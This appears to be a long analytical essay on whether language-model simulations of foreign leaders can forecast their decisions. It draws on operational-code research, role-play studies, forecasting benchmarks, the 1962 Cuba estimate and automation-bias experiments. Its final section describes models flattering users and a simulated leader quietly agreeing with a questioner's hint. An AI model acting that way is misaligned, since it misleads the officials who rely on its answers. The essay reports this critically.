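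Saddam expressed the same general outlook to crowds as to his ministers. He saw a hostile world, favoured conflict and thought he could shape events. The largest difference was in complexity, since he acknowledged more nuance in private. Some of the smaller differences look strategic. In public, he portrayed the United States as more hostile and Iraq as less aggressive than he did in private, and he claimed more influence over Israel than he privately thought he had.

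This is impressive evidence that a dictator's speeches can reveal his general beliefs, but the match is looser than it sounds. If leaders' scores follow a bell curve, about a third of all leaders fall between the average and one standard deviation above it. The 16 comparisons also overlap, because the overall scores include what Saddam said about the three countries. He may have been performing for his ministers as well as for the public, so the tapes are not a direct record of what he thought.

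### Saddam's weapons

The most important question about Saddam in 2002 was whether he still had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had destroyed most of them in 1991, largely in secret and without records good enough to prove it. Its government then spent years obstructing inspectors. American investigators later concluded that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted while leaving Iran unsure whether he was still armed. Some historians put more weight on confusion inside the regime and on officials who kept hiding things after he had told them to cooperate, which would make the obstruction partly a case for Allison's second model.

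By then Iraq's denial that it had such weapons was essentially true, but after so much obstruction, few foreign governments believed it. A simulated Saddam could have repeated the denial or responded defiantly to questions about inspectors, and either answer would have sounded like him. An analyst could not have learned from either one whether the weapons existed, because Saddam had good reasons to behave in much the same way with or without them.

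So his public record was misleading about his weapons, even though it was informative about his outlook. A simulation built from it might have correctly shown that he distrusted the United States and feared Iran, and an analyst who had checked those points could easily have trusted its output about the weapons too.

### Who shapes the record

Even when a leader does not intend to deceive, other people have shaped most of the text that bears his name. Schafer (2000), in *Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance*, lists the influence of advisers and the difference between prepared and spontaneous remarks among the field's open problems. Walker and colleagues do not try to separate a president's beliefs from those of the people who help write his speeches, and treat the result as the administration's operational code. This is sensible for studying a government, but a persona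 prompt made from the same speeches is meant to represent one man.

*Bill Clinton's operational code* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2000) compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks and concluded that spontaneous remarks better measure a leader's personal tendencies. Anyone simulating a leader should therefore give extra weight to unscripted interviews and press conferences. But many authoritarian leaders seldom face questions they haven't approved, so this material is scarcest in the countries where it would help most.

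Translation also changes the record. In 1956 Khrushchev told Western ambassadors, in his interpreter's English, "We will bury you." The Russian phrase is closer to a boast that communism would outlive capitalism. The operational code's rules count burying someone as a hostile act, but not outliving them. Translation is a weakness of the Saddam study too, since different translators worked on his speeches and his tapes and may account for some of the difference in complexity between them.

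The largest distortion may come from governments that control the press. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese-language documents in a large public collection of web text that developers use for training. About 3.1 million of those documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the figure ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the collection.

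To see how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the scripted articles. When asked questions in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 of these articles gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news coverage of similar events had a weaker effect. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China.

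Those models are old, but Waight and colleagues repeated several of the tests on the newest models available when the paper came out and got the same results. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also gave more favourable answers in that language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study in the paper proves that state media changed a commercial model, but together the studies make a good case that it did.

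None of the studies had a model play Xi Jinping. State media might help a model imitate his public statements, because it contains the wording his officials approved. It is much less useful for predicting his decisions, because those officials also removed signs of doubt, disagreement and failure. The model would then learn from both his reputation among outsiders and the public image his government creates.

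### Would secret intelligence be enough?

Secret information can remove some of the uncertainty that Fearon describes. An intelligence agency's simulation could draw on intercepted calls, agents' reports and diplomatic cables as well as the public record. An intercept of the finance minister's warning about the debt payment might have been enough to predict Dravik's decision. In late 2021 and early 2022, American and British intelligence correctly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, while Russian officials denied it.

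Secret intelligence can be wrong or incomplete. Before the Iraq war, an informant known as Curveball invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and American officials believed it. Some of Saddam's generals reportedly learned only a few months before the invasion that Iraq had no such weapons. An agent who had recruited one of them earlier could have honestly reported that the weapons existed. If builders add reports like these to a persona prompt, the simulation will repeat the errors in the leader's voice, and the analyst will no longer be able to tell which source they came from.

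Accurate reports also go out of date when a leader changes his mind. On 16 October 1962, the first day of his crisis meetings, Kennedy leaned towards bombing the missile sites in Cuba, but within a week he had chosen a blockade. A Soviet spy with a perfect transcript of the first day would have had excellent reason to forecast an air strike.

Even a secret archive that shows how Dravik handled ten earlier quarrels cannot show how he will react to the first foreign naval base on his border if he has never discussed one. The analyst then has to decide which earlier case the new situation most resembles. American intelligence misjudged Khrushchev's plans for Cuba in 1962 partly because it relied on what he had done before.

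Sometimes no record can reveal a decision because the leader has not yet made it. Putin said in a 2015 documentary that he ended an all-night meeting on 23 February 2014, the day after Ukraine's parliament removed the country's president, by telling his security chiefs to start work on taking Crimea. He may have been lying, and his armed forces very likely had plans already. But if his account is roughly true, a spy who had copied every document in the Kremlin a week earlier would not have found the decision.

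If Dravik is so undecided that he would close the strait in six out of ten identical crises, even the best possible simulation can only give closure a 60% probability. An analyst who predicts closure will be wrong four times in ten. It would be more useful for her to know that he has not made up his mind, but an in-character answer that announces a decision would give her no reason to suspect that.

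## Does role-play predict better than experts and direct forecasts?

Secrets and last-minute decisions make a leader hard to predict even for people who have studied him for thirty years. A simulated President Dravik can therefore be useful without being right very often, but it must be right more often than the alternatives. An analyst could instead ask a country specialist, look up how often leaders in Dravik's position have acted, or ask a language model, without role-play, for the probability that he will close the strait by Monday.

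### How well experts predict politics

The best-known research on expert forecasts is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that it began in the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many of his questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

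He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. On average, the experts did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists in a region were barely more accurate than well-read outsiders, and about 15% of the events that experts had called impossible happened.

Some people are much better at forecasting. In 2011 Tetlock and his colleagues entered a tournament funded by American intelligence and found that a small share of their volunteers were accurate year after year. These "superforecasters" typically start from the base rate (how often events of that kind happen), then adjust for the case at hand and revise their estimates in small steps. Beating the average pundit is therefore very weak evidence that a simulated leader predicts well, and a much stronger test is whether it beats a team of superforecasters.

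### Thinking as the adversary and acting it out

Officials often hear that they should put themselves in the adversary's shoes. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested that advice on nine real conflicts. Their participants were 27 postgraduate students at a naval college, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year organizational behaviour students. They asked both groups to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision.

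They compared these predictions with forecasts from role-playing, which uses several people. An administrator gives each participant a role, the participants act out the conflict, and the decision they reach becomes the forecast (Armstrong, 2001, *Role Playing*). Armstrong recommends choosing participants who are somewhat similar to the people they represent.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
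| Random guessing | 28% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts told to think as the other parties | 31% |
| Novices told to think as the other parties | 33% |
| Groups acting out the conflict | 60% |

The figure for unaided experts comes from an earlier study of eight conflicts by the same two researchers. Relative to random guessing, the experts who imagined themselves in the roles had a skill of about 0.04, and the groups had 0.44.

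Interaction probably helps because a conflict is too complicated to act out in one's head. Someone imagining Dravik has to imagine his anger at the naval base, Velland's reply, his finance minister's objection, and his answers to both, and most people stop after the anger. When a group acts out the quarrel, the person playing the finance minister argues against closure because the organisers have told her that the next debt payment depends on the transit fees, and the person playing Velland may offer to move the base. Nobody has to foresee these moves. But if the organisers don't know about the debt, they can't tell her about it, and the group will probably miss it too.

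Most of the role-players were students with short written instructions and were not imitating anyone's personality. Their success suggests that decisions depend heavily on what each party wants and who can block whom, but it is not evidence that imitating Dravik more accurately would improve the forecast.

Role-players have predicted decisions in conflicts more accurately than game theorists. In early results reported by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, 352 students who played roles predicted 61% of decisions correctly, compared with 28% for 21 game theorists. Those conflicts may not have suited game theory, so in 2005 Green added three of the types game theorists prefer. The game theorists did better on those, but over all eight conflicts they were right about 31% of the time, roughly the same as students using unaided judgement, while role-players were right about 62% of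 the time.

Armstrong, a long-standing supporter of the method, noted in his commentary *Assessing Game Theory* that role-playing beat the other methods in five of Green's first six conflicts. That is impressive, but six or nine conflicts is a small sample, even if many people make predictions about each one. Most of the evidence also comes from Green and Armstrong themselves, and many of the conflicts were commercial or industrial disputes rather than crises between states.

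Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* reports that senior American officers used role-play during the Vietnam War to evaluate bombing North Vietnam, and concluded that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing. The officers may well have been right, but this doesn't count as a successful forecast, because the government bombed anyway and nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise.

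Questioning a simulated Dravik is much closer to role thinking than to interaction, because one system simulates how one party sees the situation and nobody in the conversation has an opposing interest. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, a single model even chose for every government in the game.

Multi-agent games such as Snow Globe are more like real interaction because separate players make moves and respond to each other. But the same model often plays every part, so the players share its assumptions, and simulated advisers in at least one war game rarely disagreed even when told to. If the analyst herself plays Velland's foreign minister against a simulated Dravik, at least one participant has her own assumptions. We don't yet know whether any of these arrangements gets near 60%. Researchers could test this by having language models play the roles in conflicts like those Green and Armstrong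 used, but they would need new cases because models may have trained on the published ones.

### How to score a probability

Green and Armstrong counted right and wrong answers, but analysts usually want probabilities, which need a different score. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

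Suppose a simulated leader mobilises his army in 90 of 100 runs, so an analyst estimates a 90% chance that the real leader will mobilise. A colleague ignores the simulation and estimates 20%, because leaders have mobilised in about a fifth of similar crises.

| Forecast | Score if he does not mobilise | Score if he mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, from the runs | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.2, from the base rate | 0.04 | 0.64 |

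The real leader does not mobilise, so the colleague's score is far better. One crisis can't show that her method is better, since an event with a 90% probability fails to happen one time in ten. Over ten crises with two mobilisations, an analyst who always said 0.9 would have an average score of 0.65, and one who always said 0.2 would average 0.16.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true probability is q, the expected score for a forecast f is

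(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the same for every forecaster, and the first is zero only if the forecaster states the true probability. Of these two forecasts, 0.9 has the better expected score only if the true probability is above 0.55.

### Why 90 runs in 100 is not a 90% chance

The analyst mistakenly treated the share of runs that end in mobilisation as the leader's probability of mobilising. That share estimates how often this model, with this prompt and these settings, produces a mobilisation. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but this only gives a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour.

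Changing the temperature, the setting for randomness, makes the difference obvious. If a model picks between two one-word answers and gives one of them probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If p is 90%, "mobilise" appears in about 75% of runs at a temperature of 2, in 99% at a temperature of 0.5, and in practically all of them near 0, even though the leader and his army are the same in every case. An analyst who reports the share of runs as a probability is therefore partly reporting the temperature setting.

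Missing facts cause a separate error. Imagine that Dravik would close the strait nine times in ten if his finances were sound, and never if they were desperate. An outsider who thinks each is equally likely should put the probability of closure at

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 45%

If the prompt doesn't mention the finances, the model may assume in every run that they are sound, and closure will appear in 90% of runs. To get 45%, the builder would have to vary the unknown facts between runs in realistic proportions, which requires knowing which unknowns matter.

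Varying the persona may not add much uncertainty either. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o each of 2,368 economists' biographies and asked it to forecast the euro area's economy. For inflation in the following year, the typical spread of the simulated forecasts was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among real professional forecasters. The simulated spread was small mainly because the same model produced every forecast.

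The share of runs in which a simulated leader acts can still be useful evidence if someone calibrates it against real outcomes. If simulated leaders acted in about 90% of runs in many past cases, and the real leaders acted in 30% of those cases, an analyst should read the next 90% result as roughly a 30% chance of action. That correction needs a long record of simulations and outcomes, and no agency or company appears to have published one.

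### AI forecasters in 2026

Simulated leaders also have to be compared with AI systems that forecast without role-play. These systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events, which they did not do in 2025.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots has scored against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means the teams performed equally, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

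| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gaps in the two 2026 tournaments could easily be due to luck. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, so the best individuals are still human. Adding more bots to the team didn't help either, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

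ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, provides similar evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction platforms, which often need judgement about one-off events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time.

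Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest here, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, so the AI systems are being compared with two-year-old forecasts. The AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. One older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) supports this worry with a count from August, which found that none of 527 ForecastBench entrants had demonstrably beaten the market price it was given, though the superforecasters hadn't either.

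These objections are weaker against the Metaculus results. Metaculus's professionals make new forecasts for every tournament, and in the spring Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. Good Judgment wrote that the professionals had won every Metaculus tournament by a large margin, but the 2026 results have made that claim out of date.

The evidence on geopolitics is thinner. The spring questions came from 17 categories, and typical ones concerned Tesla's deliveries or a stock market filing by OpenAI. Metaculus reported results by question format, not by subject. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench includes few of the novel geopolitical questions that decision-makers ask. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August, AI agents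 held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest standings are public.

AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, such as what Dravik will do if Velland cancels the base. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Conditional questions are a natural use for a simulated leader, since an analyst can change the situation and ask again. But role-play gives the model no new information about the effects of cancelling the base, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to fix this weakness.

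### Role-play against a direct question

The most useful experiment would give one model the same information about leaders' upcoming decisions, and compare the choices it makes when role-playing those leaders with the probabilities it gives when asked directly. No published study appears to have done this, including the 12 papers that Pozniak and Sania found in their large search. Several studies compare role-play or storytelling with direct questions on other subjects, and on balance they favour asking directly.

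Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models questions about events after their training cutoffs, together with summaries of recent news. In one version, each model forecast the answer directly. In the other, it wrote a script set on the day the answer became known, in which Tetlock and the polling analyst Nate Silver discuss what happened. The news summaries were the same in both. These are the Brier scores for five of the models:

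| Model | Direct forecast | Script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

All of the 12 models except Qwen3-235B did worse with the script. For o3, the best direct forecaster, the script removed more than half of its advantage over always guessing 50%. The models are now old, and the characters were commentators looking back, not leaders making decisions. The result is still a warning, because a persona prompt also instructs the model to perform convincingly, which may not lead it to the most probable decision.

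An older study, *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024), found the opposite. It asked GPT-4 to write a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, looks back on a year of inflation figures from after the model's stated training cutoff of September 2021. The simulated Powell's figures were on average about as accurate as a well-known survey of consumers' expectations, while those of an unnamed economics professor in a similar story were rarely accurate. GPT-4 also named winners of the 2022 Academy Awards more accurately when asked for a story than when asked directly.

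This is limited support for leader simulations, because GPT-4 refused to forecast inflation when asked directly, which left no direct forecast to compare with the simulated Powell's. The simulated Powell was also reporting economic data rather than making a decision. When Pham and Cunningham added the news that Russia had invaded Ukraine, his inflation figures became less accurate, even though the invasion pushed actual prices up. Leakage could also explain the award results, since OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training included a small amount of text from after its main cutoff. Pham and Cunningham checked for this with basketball results and lottery numbers, which GPT-4 got wrong, but it could still have picked up something as widely reported as the Oscars.

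In the cleanest comparison, Iadisernia and Camassa ran the same forecasts with and without the economists' biographies and found no measurable difference in accuracy. They cite an earlier study by Hansen and colleagues in which removing personas did make forecasts worse. Those personas described actual participants in a forecasting survey, while Iadisernia and Camassa used generic ones and deleted any that named a real person. Detailed descriptions of real people may therefore help where generic ones don't. Both studies concern economists predicting the economy, which is a different task from predicting what an economist or a president will do.

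Opinion research offers a closer parallel. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reworded survey prompts so that the model described a respondent in the third person instead of answering as one. With two of the models tested, this brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones on most questions. The change might have worked because it made the model less likely to give answers that look good or agree with the user, or because the model was now predicting instead of role-playing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but analysts can easily make the same change by asking "What will Dravik do?" instead of "You are Dravik. What do you do?"

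Direct questions may also predict leaders' decisions better because they can steer the model toward the status quo. Metaculus prompts its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Asking a model to play a president in a crisis and say what he will do steers it toward action instead, because a decision to wait makes a less interesting reply.

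If role-play has an advantage, it may come from the leader's profile rather than from having the model answer in the first person. A persona may bring out knowledge about the individual that a general question misses, and a profile of a judge's philosophy did help models predict dissents. But an analyst can paste Dravik's profile into a direct question too.

### How many decisions a test needs

Settling this takes more decisions than most people expect. Suppose a simple rule is right 60% of the time and a simulation is really right 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% two-sided test, researchers need about

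n = (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180

independent yes-or-no decisions. The number depends heavily on how good the simulation is:

| True accuracy of the simulation | Decisions needed to distinguish it from 60% |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 740 |
| 70% | about 180 |
| 80% | about 42 |
| 90% | about 17 |

Researchers could therefore confirm the accuracy of an excellent simulation quickly. They could not confirm that of a moderately good one, which is a more realistic hope, from a single leader's major crises, because a president who faces two a year for 20 years would face only 40.

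The word "independent" makes matters worse. If Dravik makes ten decisions in one quarrel, they are likely to go together, and a simulation that misreads his mood will get several of them wrong at once. For groups of m decisions with a correlation of r between them, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 180 decisions in 18 crises of ten each, and a correlation of 0.3, the test is worth only about 49 independent decisions.

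When two methods predict the same decisions, only those that exactly one method gets right help show which is better. If role-play is right 70% of the time, direct questioning is right 60% of the time, and exactly one of them is right in 30% of cases, detecting the difference takes about 230 decisions. Metaculus had 99 shared questions in the spring, too few to tell whether the professionals or the bots were better.

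### A fair test

Researchers can get enough decisions for a test by pooling them across leaders. Six unrelated decisions from each of forty heads of government would give 240, most of them routine. The result would show whether the method works in general, but not whether the simulation of any one leader is accurate.

A good test would run roughly as follows:

1. **Write the questions in advance.** Each has a deadline and a rule that decides the answer, such as "Will Dravik's government stop any merchant ship in the strait before 1 March?"
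2. **Use only future events.** *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) built its test around a conflict that began after its models had finished training.
3. **Give every method the same material.** The same model receives the same profile, news and date, and answers once in character, over many runs, and once in the third person with a probability. A third version has several agents act out the dispute, including ministers who can object.
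4. **Include serious competitors.** These are the base rate, the rule that the leader does what he did last time, country specialists, and a team of experienced forecasters who can discuss and update. If a prediction market covers the question, either every method sees the price or none does.
5. **Calibrate the run frequencies on separate questions.** Otherwise role-play might lose only because its raw percentages are too extreme.
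6. **Lock the answers before the deadline and publish all of them.** The main comparison is the difference in Brier scores, with an allowance for decisions that belong to the same leader or crisis.

The third step matters most. If a model role-playing Dravik in the first person with a long profile predicts better than a model asked a one-line question with no profile, nobody can tell whether the role-play or the profile improved the predictions. An intelligence agency could run the whole test in about a year on systems it already has, and could add a version with classified documents to see how much they improve the forecasts.

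## How a simulated adversary can mislead policymakers

Governments will probably use simulated leaders without waiting for such a test. Suppose an ally of Velland is considering a naval escort for grain ships in President Dravik's strait. An analyst describes the plan to a simulated Dravik, who complains bitterly but lets the convoy through in 18 of 20 runs, although the real Dravik would fire on it.

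The analyst knows that a model wrote the replies, but they sound like Dravik and give reasons he might give, so she starts to treat them as evidence about him. She reports in her memo that he would probably tolerate an escort, and notes that nobody has tested the simulation's accuracy. Her manager's summary keeps the finding but omits the note to save space. The minister's one-page brief also omits the word "probably". Planners then try ten versions of the escort on the simulation and choose the one that the simulated Dravik accepts most often. A week before the convoy sails, the real Dravik calls up his naval reserves. Officials decide that he is bluffing, because the simulated Dravik always blustered before giving way.

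The planners' search adds an error of its own. Suppose that each of the ten plans really has a 50% chance of success, and that the simulation's estimates are right on average but typically off by 10 percentage points. The planners will tend to pick a plan whose estimate is too high. If they compare k plans, the winner's apparent chance of success will average

50% + 10% × m(k)

Here m(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard bell curve. With ten plans, m is about 1.5 and the winner appears to have a 65% chance. With a thousand, m is about 3.2 and the apparent chance rises to 82%. The winner's real chance is 50% in both cases. Slunkin's proposed system, in which agents would negotiate thousands of times before recommending moves, would be especially prone to this error.

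### The September 1962 estimate

American intelligence analysts made a similar mistake in 1962 with their own mental picture of Nikita Khrushchev. Soviet ships were carrying large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September the intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They acknowledged that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged such a move "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything Moscow had yet tried. Missile equipment had reached western Cuba a day or two before the estimate was issued.

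CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the estimate that Moscow would not put missiles in Cuba "one of the greatest estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence. Kent chaired the board responsible for it. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he explained that his analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they reasoned from what they knew of Soviet leaders. Those leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts thought they must know how furious Americans were about Castro. To the analysts, the pattern of Soviet policy strongly suggested that Moscow would not take such a risk in Cuba.

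Kent thought analysts can usually predict what a foreign leader will do because he is sane, has to consult advisers, knows his country's interests and is well informed. His analysts failed to predict that Khrushchev would put missiles in Cuba, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort that the United States had reacted as strongly as they expected, which meant that Khrushchev had misjudged. But their job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, whether or not it was wise.

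Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concluded that the analysts had in effect imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. This is mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons as the analyst does. Their reasoning depended on the belief that Moscow knew how angry Americans were, and Smith found no sign that anyone had tested it. By Smith's account, Khrushchev expected that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. A CIA working paper (1964) similarly examined why Khrushchev had thought, at least until September, that Washington would very probably acquiesce. He may have reasoned well from a false belief about the United States.

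Kent knew about the danger. He called seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of the job, and compared critics who recommended it to people who tell pastry cooks about flour. Smith's main lesson is that knowing about such traps does not protect analysts from them. A simulated Khrushchev built from the same cautious record would probably have supported the estimate while sounding like Khrushchev.

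The estimate's effect on policy is easy to exaggerate. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, shows that the government had already restricted U-2 spy flights over Cuba on 10 September, because senior officials feared an uproar if Cuba's new air defences shot down a plane. But the estimate made it harder for the CIA's acting director to get the restrictions lifted, and bad weather delayed the remaining flights. No U-2 photographed the area around the missile sites for 45 days, until 14 October. Meanwhile, officials cited reassuring pictures from the restricted flights to rebut critics who thought the government was doing too little. Holland considers this gap in the photography more serious than the wrong prediction, and he is probably right, since one good photograph would have corrected the prediction.

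*Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, a cable about the estimate, keeps the main caveat, that missiles are unlikely unless there is "a radical change in Soviet policy not presently indicated". But a caveat like that gives officials little to act on, because it doesn't mention any sign by which they could recognise the change.

One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did expect missiles. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, reports that McCone raised the possibility on 10 August and at least twice more that month. He had trouble persuading others. Holland reports that McCone had hurt his credibility by suggesting a staged attack on the American base at Guantánamo, and Kent later pointed out that the president's four leading Soviet experts would have opposed him. Officials also had good reason to doubt reports from people in Cuba, because earlier U-2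 flights, Lehman notes, had shown repeated stories about missile bases to be false.

Discounting a report can be reasonable and still lead to disaster. Suppose analysts are five times as likely to receive a report of missiles when the missiles exist as when they don't. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who starts with a 20% chance of missiles should raise it to 56%, while one who starts at 2% should raise it only to 9%. Both have handled the report correctly, but only the first is likely to demand a reconnaissance flight. Similarly, if a simulation wrongly persuades officials that Dravik would never fire on a convoy, they can reason correctly from that belief and still dismiss a warning that he will.

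### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Officials may also trust a simulation partly because it is a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most of the ten rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

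Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to be the most easily swayed. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from the AI:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

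The pattern fits their theory, but the differences are modest. The last column probably depends on few people, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The advice was often right, so these figures show how often AI influenced people, not how often it misled them.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) estimated how often people follow AI advice when it is wrong. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following wrong advice, compared with 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the two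 surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets received a small course credit and were much better at the practice rounds.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. Each of the 702 participants played five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about four rounds out of nine, so participants would have received AI advice in easier rounds about 1,560 times. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, so it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. Too little trust can still do harm. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

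The cadets changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). The description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. A label such as "built from classified profiles" could similarly make officials trust a simulated Dravik more without making it more accurate.

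Neither experiment used a language model, and an analyst assessing Dravik has no picture to check the answer against. Evidence about people who use language models at work is less direct. In a 2025 survey of 319 such people by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output. The survey relied on self-reports, and the respondents were not intelligence analysts.

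Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), an account of a February panel, summarises a survey of 5,000 public servants. More than 90% saw great potential for AI in government, but only 26% said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks. Robyn Scott, whose company trains officials, warned the audience about "sleeping at the wheel" once a system is usually right. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite supports her warning. It found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a simulated Dravik predicts a hundred summits and sanctions votes correctly, officials may trust it most in the rare crisis for which that record is least relevant.

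### Agreement, shared models and a planted record

Language models also tend to agree with their users, since tuning on human approval rewards flattery too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Role-play can hide the problem. If an official asks, "You're bluffing about the convoy, aren't you?", the simulated Dravik may deny it furiously and then stand aside, as the question implied he would. The official doesn't notice that the model has agreed with the hint, because Dravik sounds combative. An analyst can check for this by asking again with the opposite hint. If the decision changes with the hint, it reflects the questioner's expectations more than Dravik's likely behavior.

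When several agencies rely on the same model, their agreement means less. Suppose five agencies each have a 30% chance of misjudging Dravik in the same way. If their errors are independent, all five will do so with a probability of

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

If several agencies all repeat the answer of one model that is wrong 30% of the time, the probability that they are all wrong is also 30%. Real agencies fall somewhere between that case and full independence. Human analysts share assumptions too, and the 1962 estimate was wrong even though Kent's process sent such papers through at least eight stages of review. But using the same model makes agencies' judgments even less independent. Pozniak and Sania warn that such failures could spread across ministries and allied governments, and that secrecy makes it hard to know how many depend on the same system. A minister who hears the same forecast from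 two allies should therefore ask which model each of them used.

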